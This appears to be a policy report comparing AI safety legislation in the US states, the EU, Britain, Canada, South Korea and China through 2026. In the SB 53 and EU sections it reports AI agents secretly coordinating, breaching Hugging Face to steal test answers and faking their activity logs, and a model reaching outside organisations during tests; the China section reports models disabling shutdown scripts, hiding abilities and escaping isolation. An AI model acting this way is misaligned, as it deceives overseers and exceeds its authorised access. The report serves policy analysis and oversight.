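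Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The amendments removed:

- the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- the yearly audit by an outside firm;
- the special protections for employees and contractors who report safety concerns;
- nine tenths of the maximum fines, which fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones;
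- coverage of models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller models that learn from its outputs.

Most of the new text comes from California's SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the framework and the reports on new models. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a dedicated office, which California lacks, in the Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may build, release or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying a share of its costs. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also lets the office write rules and consider further reporting duties.

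These powers may matter more than the size of the fines. An office with its own income and staff can extend a law without returning to the legislature, and it has a reason to defend that law. Such an office seems to fit Patashnik's account of the organisations that help a reform last.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would not have replaced state rules with federal safety rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise among Republicans had collapsed just before the vote, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the opposition came from both parties and included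 40 attorneys general.

Eight days later, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A second attempt in Congress to override state laws also failed.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order could not cancel a state law, since only Congress or the courts can do that, but it could make such laws expensive to keep and might discourage other states from passing them.

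In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the "minimally burdensome" federal standard it wanted Congress to pass. According to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), the administration defended the framework by pointing to "woke" laws in Democratic states, with the Colorado AI Act and the RAISE Act as examples. The word "woke" describes the RAISE Act poorly, since the act's final text is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

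### Colorado's law

The Justice Department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law was over Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Colorado law, signed in May 2024, concerned discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions, not catastrophic risk. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June.

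The AI developer xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

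Colorado's legislators introduced a replacement for the 2024 law on 1 May, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It keeps duties to tell people when automated systems materially influence important decisions about them. It also gives people who receive an unfavourable decision the right to correct their data and, in some cases, to have a person reconsider the decision.

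The lawsuit may have hurried the repeal, but it was not the only cause. Industry had criticised the law from the start, legislators were already trying to amend it before xAI sued, and Polis had supported the ten-year moratorium. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal against state AI laws singled out the Colorado law in July 2026, two months after its repeal.

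Colorado's replacement law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's case could delay it. The state published draft rules on 6 October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general's staff offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

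This is a clear retreat, but the Justice Department's argument depended on the law's treatment of race and sex. SB 53 contains nothing comparable, so the retreat is a poor guide to how SB 53 would fare in court.

### The case for one national rule

A better argument against state frontier laws than the one about "woke" AI is that the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there, because developers usually release the same model across the country. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide and that lawmakers in Sacramento and Albany should not make policy for the whole nation. He also said a costly patchwork of rules would hurt America in its race with China.

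Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, make a constitutional version of this argument. Courts read the Constitution as barring states from excessively burdening interstate trade, even when Congress has not acted. They argue that California's and New York's proposals risked violating this rule because their out-of-state costs would far outweigh their local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, but their argument deserves an answer on its merits. In 2023, the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

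The count of 1,000 bills also exaggerates the patchwork, because most bills fail and few concern frontier models. By October 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Cooley's lawyers think a developer can use largely the same compliance programme in California and New York. Both states also let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if one is created. The patchwork complaint is much stronger for laws like Colorado's, which affect thousands of ordinary businesses, than for laws that cover a handful of very rich developers.

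The main disagreement is over what would replace the state laws. Few supporters of SB 53 would object to a federal law that was at least as strong, but the 2025 moratorium included no federal safety standard. Some supporters would not accept SB 53 itself as the national rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, and quotes Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough". AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, is more favourable and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes quickly.

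### SB 53's first year

In February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation of a violation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. An outside group could make this accusation because OpenAI's framework was public and binding, but only the attorney general could sue over it. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so it is hard to judge how well developers have complied.

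In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 joined an attack that breached Hugging Face, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they faked parts of their own activity logs. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

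The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains how this could happen. It has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

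LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that the first three did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. Faking activity logs looks like deception, but OpenAI could argue that an attack to cheat on a test did not materially raise the risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. SB 1047 would not have required an injury, and its list of possible incidents included a model acting without a user's request, but it too required a demonstrable increase in risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener said Newsom should have kept the original bill.

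The gap is serious because SB 53 exists mainly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes how governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure under SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by giving governments better information in the meantime, but a reporting rule that applies mostly after people have been hurt provides that information late. The public learned of the breach anyway, and Alabama's attorney general, who has no frontier law to enforce, subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

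The Carnegie study calls SB 53 a critical first step but finds that California needs better capacity to evaluate models, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. Two of the study's authors, Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also worked on the state report behind SB 53, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Because they are judging their own idea, the gaps they identify are more persuasive than their praise.

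New York's law uses the same four categories as California's, so it has the same flaw. New York's new office might be able to correct this by requiring further reports, whereas California's legislature would probably have to amend the statute.

In response to the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to prepare new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

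On 18 November Newsom's administration recommended going much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input, a power that SB 1047 did not include.

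### Whether small steps regained the lost ground

California is probably the best evidence from these years that people can recover from a defeat in AI safety policy through smaller steps. The governor vetoed Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, but Wiener won much of its disclosure regime in 2025, and a year later the same governor was proposing most of the rest of the bill. The steps also built on one another, as Lindblom's seriality requires. New York and Illinois followed California's model, and the two auditing laws of 2026 begin to supply the independent auditors that SB 1047 would have needed. As a statute, SB 53 is also harder to undo than Biden's federal reporting duty, which used the same compute threshold but was revoked with a single signature.

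New York's experience is less encouraging because it shows that a modest first law can limit the next one as well as support it. The state's legislature had already voted for audits and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but California's weaker law gave Governor Hochul a ready-made text to replace those provisions.

The breach at Hugging Face also did much to prompt the stronger proposals of 2026. Newsom ordered new plans two months after it, which is closer to what Baumgartner and Jones would predict than to steady accumulation. SB 53 still helped, because it gave legislators a specific definition to criticise and an agency to question, so they did not have to start from nothing.

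The delay also left California without two safeguards. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from January 2026, and its requirement that developers have a working way to shut down their models would have been in force before the agents attacked Hugging Face. California still requires neither. Newsom's proposals are only recommendations, and he leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. Congress could also undo the steps already taken, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and several federal bills in 2026 contained clauses to override state rules.

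## Laws delayed, withdrawn or never introduced in Europe and elsewhere

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, more than a year before California had a frontier AI law, and the act covers far more than frontier models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has since withdrawn a separate proposal on liability. Lawmakers have also postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but its duties on general-purpose models began on time. Britain has promised a frontier AI bill since 2024 but has not yet published one.

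### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and could have presumed that a company's fault caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise.

Suppose hiring software unfairly rejects a job applicant. Under ordinary fault rules, the applicant has to prove that the company was careless and that this led to the rejection, which is very hard without access to the software. Under the directive, if the applicant proved that the company had broken a relevant duty and that the breach had probably affected the result, the company could have been left to prove that the breach did not cause the rejection.

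The directive seemed to be moving again in early 2025. On 21 January, Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of it, set out a timetable for adopting it within about a year, and a six-week consultation opened on 3 February. Eight days later the Commission listed it for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Inside Global Tech's *The future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew it in October.

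Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the directive's prospects were already poor. Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris on the same day that the Commission published its list, so the speech itself almost certainly came too late to affect the decision. Many in Europe also opposed the directive. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary.

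Critics called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, while some in industry hoped it would simplify a patchwork of rules. Nobody lost an existing right, because the directive had never become law. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules make producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. But those rules cover injury and damage to property or data, so they would not help the job applicant.

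### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require developers to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Act treats a system as high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending or policing, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device.

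| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | In force, with new bans added |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
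| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the original version, in which the rules for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or guidelines were ready, and no later than December 2027. The final law drops this mechanism and fixes the start at December 2027. Companies now know when the rules will start, and slow work on standards can no longer delay them, but the rules also can't start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

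The European Parliament and EU ministers adopted the law in June 2026, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry trade body. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that standards and national supervisors were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This argument is serious because a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, it has to guess what counts as adequate human oversight, pay for a system built on that guess, and perhaps pay again when the standard appears.

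Governments caused some of this trouble. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for supervision. The deadline was August 2025. Punishing companies for missing a deadline would have been awkward when most governments had missed one too. A critic could answer that the people these systems judge had done nothing wrong and still lost 16 months of protection.

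Competitiveness mattered as well. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay four months later. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules, but it is hard to say how much this contributed, since European companies were asking for the same thing. American pressure also does not explain why the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, were not delayed.

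Digital rights groups such as EDRi opposed the wider package as a rollback of fundamental rights. According to its text, the new regulation keeps the level of protection unchanged, but this is doubtful even after 2028. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start probably exempts more systems permanently. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude functions such as user assistance and convenience, and it replaces a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

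Other parts of the Omnibus are stricter than the old law. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers of general image tools must also take reasonable precautions against such uses. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for supervising many of the products that developers build on their own models.

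### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The rules on general-purpose models matter most for frontier AI. They apply to models trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, may pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that may pose such risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

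A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025, its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

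Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta therefore remained bound by the law after refusing to sign, whereas Mistral and Z.ai could ignore their Seoul promise without consequence.

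In the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not fine anyone. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an official said in March 2026 that larger developers were hesitant to share information, even the mandatory summary of their training data.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order developers to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The AI Office can also fine a company for misleading answers or for refusing access.

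The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that most of them had not yet been talking to the office informally. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He also called the AI Act "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the EU had postponed the high-risk rules six weeks earlier.

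The summer's breaches were the office's first hard case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the first breach from a company blog post. Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The office later asked how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

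Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It had not fined anyone or restricted a model.

The act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission's best reply is that the act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that stem from development, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. If the companies' lawyers win, Europe will have roughly the same gap as California, where the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold.

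The AI Office may also be understaffed. Before its powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, compared with more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups objected that the strictest duties still depend on developers' own reports, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. European oversight of frontier AI still has a stronger mandate, more legal force and more potential access to models than it did in mid-2024, although four months of requests are a modest start.

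### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise then slipped several times:

- In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. It did not list an AI bill.
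- In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding.
- In February 2025, the month that Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, *The Guardian* reported that the bill would not appear before the summer. Labour sources told the paper that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration.
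- In June 2025 Kyle put the bill off to the next session of Parliament, at least a year away, so that it could become a larger one that also dealt with copyright.

That session began in 2026, and no frontier bill has appeared, which makes this another case of dismantling by default.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, require incident reports or stop a release. SB 1047 would have filled several of these gaps in California. There was a case for waiting to legislate in Britain, because most frontier developers are based in America or China and a strict law might have lost UK AISI their goodwill.

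The UK government's position began to change after the summer's incidents. In September a spokesperson said ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect essential services from AI and to get serious incidents and near misses reported.

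Ministers soon proposed a new clause for that bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could gain much of what Labour promised in 2024 without a frontier AI bill. But a power to inspect companies would not by itself require them to be safe, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

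In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when early laws to protect children in mills achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors. Britain now has the opposite problem, because it has the experts but no law for them to enforce.

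### Canada and South Korea

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed without a final vote. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. Critics complained that the government had consulted too little and left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. Ministers proposed extensive amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems. A committee was still working through the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended the bill. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said he would not simply bring the act back. That left a voluntary code from 2023 as Canada's main rules for developers of advanced AI.

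South Korea, by contrast, brought its AI law into force on schedule. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, although a new president had taken office in between. Companies must label AI-generated content and arrange human oversight of systems used in areas such as health care and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must also identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000, is too small to matter to a frontier developer. Delaying fines does less harm than delaying the whole law, because companies still have to start appointing people and building procedures. However, Europe's experience in March 2026 suggests that some will wait until the fines begin.

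### Which losses are easiest to recover

A postponed duty is the easiest to recover because it takes effect on a fixed date unless its opponents pass another law. The EU's high-risk rules will apply in December 2027 even if nobody campaigns for them, but they could still be replaced or postponed again. Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced it before it ever applied, and the EU changed its own deadline less than a week before it arrived.

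A withdrawn or lapsed proposal at least leaves a text that someone can reuse. In Canada, a government could introduce an updated version of the old bill whenever Parliament was sitting. The AI Liability Directive would be harder to revive, since only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind. The Commission would have to reverse its own decision and then win over governments that had failed to agree the first time.

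Britain may pass its promised measure before Europe revives the Liability Directive, even though Europe had a finished proposal and Britain never introduced a bill, having only a sentence in a manifesto. A British government with a Commons majority can legislate quickly once it wants to, and adding a clause to an existing bill is quicker still.

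## China's AI safety rules over the same years

China had binding rules on generative AI by August 2023, almost a year before Labour promised Britain a frontier AI bill, and it added to them every year from 2024 to 2026. These additions have encouraged the idea that China advanced on AI safety while the West retreated, which is only partly true because the binding rules mostly concern what AI services tell or show the public. Nearly all of the Chinese documents on loss of control and dangerous weapons are voluntary.

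The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials apply it to risks ranging from biological weapons to forbidden remarks about the Communist Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals remain central to this idea, and that parts of it are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". We therefore learn little from counting Chinese "AI safety" measures unless we know what each one is for.

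### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

The main rules are the interim measures on generative AI. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. A company that wants to launch a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion goes through roughly these steps:

1. It registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and explains what the algorithm does.
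2. It tests the model against a national standard and writes a security assessment.
3. It sends the assessment to the regulator's provincial office, along with accounts that let officials question the model themselves.
4. The central regulator decides whether to complete the registration. After launch, the company must keep removing unlawful content.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process, 238 of them in that year alone.

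The testing standard, first published as a technical document in early 2024, lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable.

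The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set that it ought to answer, or 15 in a sample of 300. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

The 2024 document also told developers to be careful with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for models helping with malware or biological and chemical weapons. It set no test or threshold for these abilities, so a developer could meet every numerical requirement without finding out whether its model could help a novice make a pathogen.

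Officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly, order corrections or suspend the service. They can also impose fines under other laws. Their strongest sanction is to withhold registration, because a company can't lawfully open its service to the public without it. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can block a release. China has the compulsory pre-launch check that many Western safety advocates want, but uses it mainly to inspect a chatbot's answers for unlawful content.

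China relaxed even its content rules when they threatened to slow the industry. Officials first drafted a requirement that all training data comply with the government's information controls and reflect socialist values. The requirement would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, and it never took effect.

Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a mark people can notice and another hidden in the file's data. Platforms must check for these marks. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) lists labelling among the main reasons enforcement intensified in 2026. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator's targets included the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI. Labels help against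 fraud and fake news, but they don't address dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to hack into a bank.

### From the 2024 plenum to the third safety framework

Frontier risks entered Chinese policy mainly through Party statements and technical guidance. In July 2024 a plenum of the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Plenum decisions set priorities for ministries and regulators, though they are not law.

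That September, the standards committee TC260, which works under the internet regulator's guidance, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Most of it dealt with familiar problems such as biased data and leaks. It also warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people, but it listed this among ethical risks and proposed little to prevent it.

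In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find flaws, protect data and be more open. The China Media Project recounts that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" with Western developers. The commitments resembled the White House commitments of 2023 more than the Seoul ones, because the Chinese companies did not promise to define dangerous capabilities or to stop if they found them.

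The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted internationally around the Paris summit in February 2025. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, but it is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) credits it with bringing together leading experts but says it faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence. That July it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the *World AI Conference Recap* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

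The second framework, dated 15 September 2025, treated frontier risks more seriously. It made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and added the danger that models would spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) described a move from a static list of risks to managing them throughout a system's life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework was not binding but might preview future standards, and possibly regulations.

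The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI oversight into national law. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats the article as a policy signal that gives companies no new binding duties.

TC260 published the third framework on 14 September 2026, after a summer in which American models broke into outside systems during tests. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators and escaped isolation to attack real systems. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself in a self-accelerating way, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. A nine-page appendix covers how to manage the risks of AI agents.

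The same document is about frontier safety, but it also has industrial and political aims. It makes innovation and development the "first priority", lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, and includes illegal output among the consequences of poor training data.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that three versions of the framework in three years showed a rhythm of "small steps, quickly taken". He acknowledged that the framework was guidance, but said regulators could hold companies to it, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). They may well do so, since the testing standard for chatbots also began as a technical document. But TC260 has yet to turn its warnings about deception and self-improvement into a test that developers must pass.

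| Measure | Date | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing of public AI services | August 2023 | Yes | Political and other unlawful content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised yearly | No | Everything from bias to loss of control |
| Companies' safety commitments | December 2024 | No | Internal testing, data security, openness |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Yes | Deception with AI-generated content |
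| Cybersecurity Law amendment | January 2026 | Yes, but no new AI duties for companies | General support and oversight of AI |
| Rules on human-like AI services | 2026 | Yes | Protection of minors |
| Export controls on AI technology | Draft, October 2026 | Not yet | National security, including some cyber tools |

The rules on human-like services ban AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The same issue covers a TC260 report that proposed eight new standards for AI agents, six of them priorities for the next one to two years. The standards might eventually give the framework's warnings more force.

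Chinese agencies can also act quickly without a new law. In March 2026, after the agent software OpenClaw became popular, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on the software, which drew over a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

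### The comprehensive law that keeps slipping

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise to legislate for AI's "healthy development". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the government as much more cautious after an earlier wave of enthusiasm. After issuing its generative AI rules, the regulator avoided new binding law and kept its influence through TC260's annual frameworks.

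China and Britain each delayed a promised AI law without announcing a change of mind, and concerns about competitiveness probably mattered in both countries. Unlike Britain, China had other binding rules on AI.

China may now be reviving its plan for an AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said China would speed up work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and build safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang gave no date. Scholars have published their own drafts, but the earlier plans are a reason not to expect a law soon.

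### What Chinese developers test and publish

Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the six months before its publication in May 2024. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. That is nearly a fourfold rise in two years, although the later figures are for single months. Universities host most of the research groups, so the papers are better evidence of academic interest than of what companies do before releasing a model.

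Chinese AI companies publish much less, and they scored poorly in the Future of Life Institute's index. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without a proper safety report. It added safety evaluations to the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, after referees asked for more detail.

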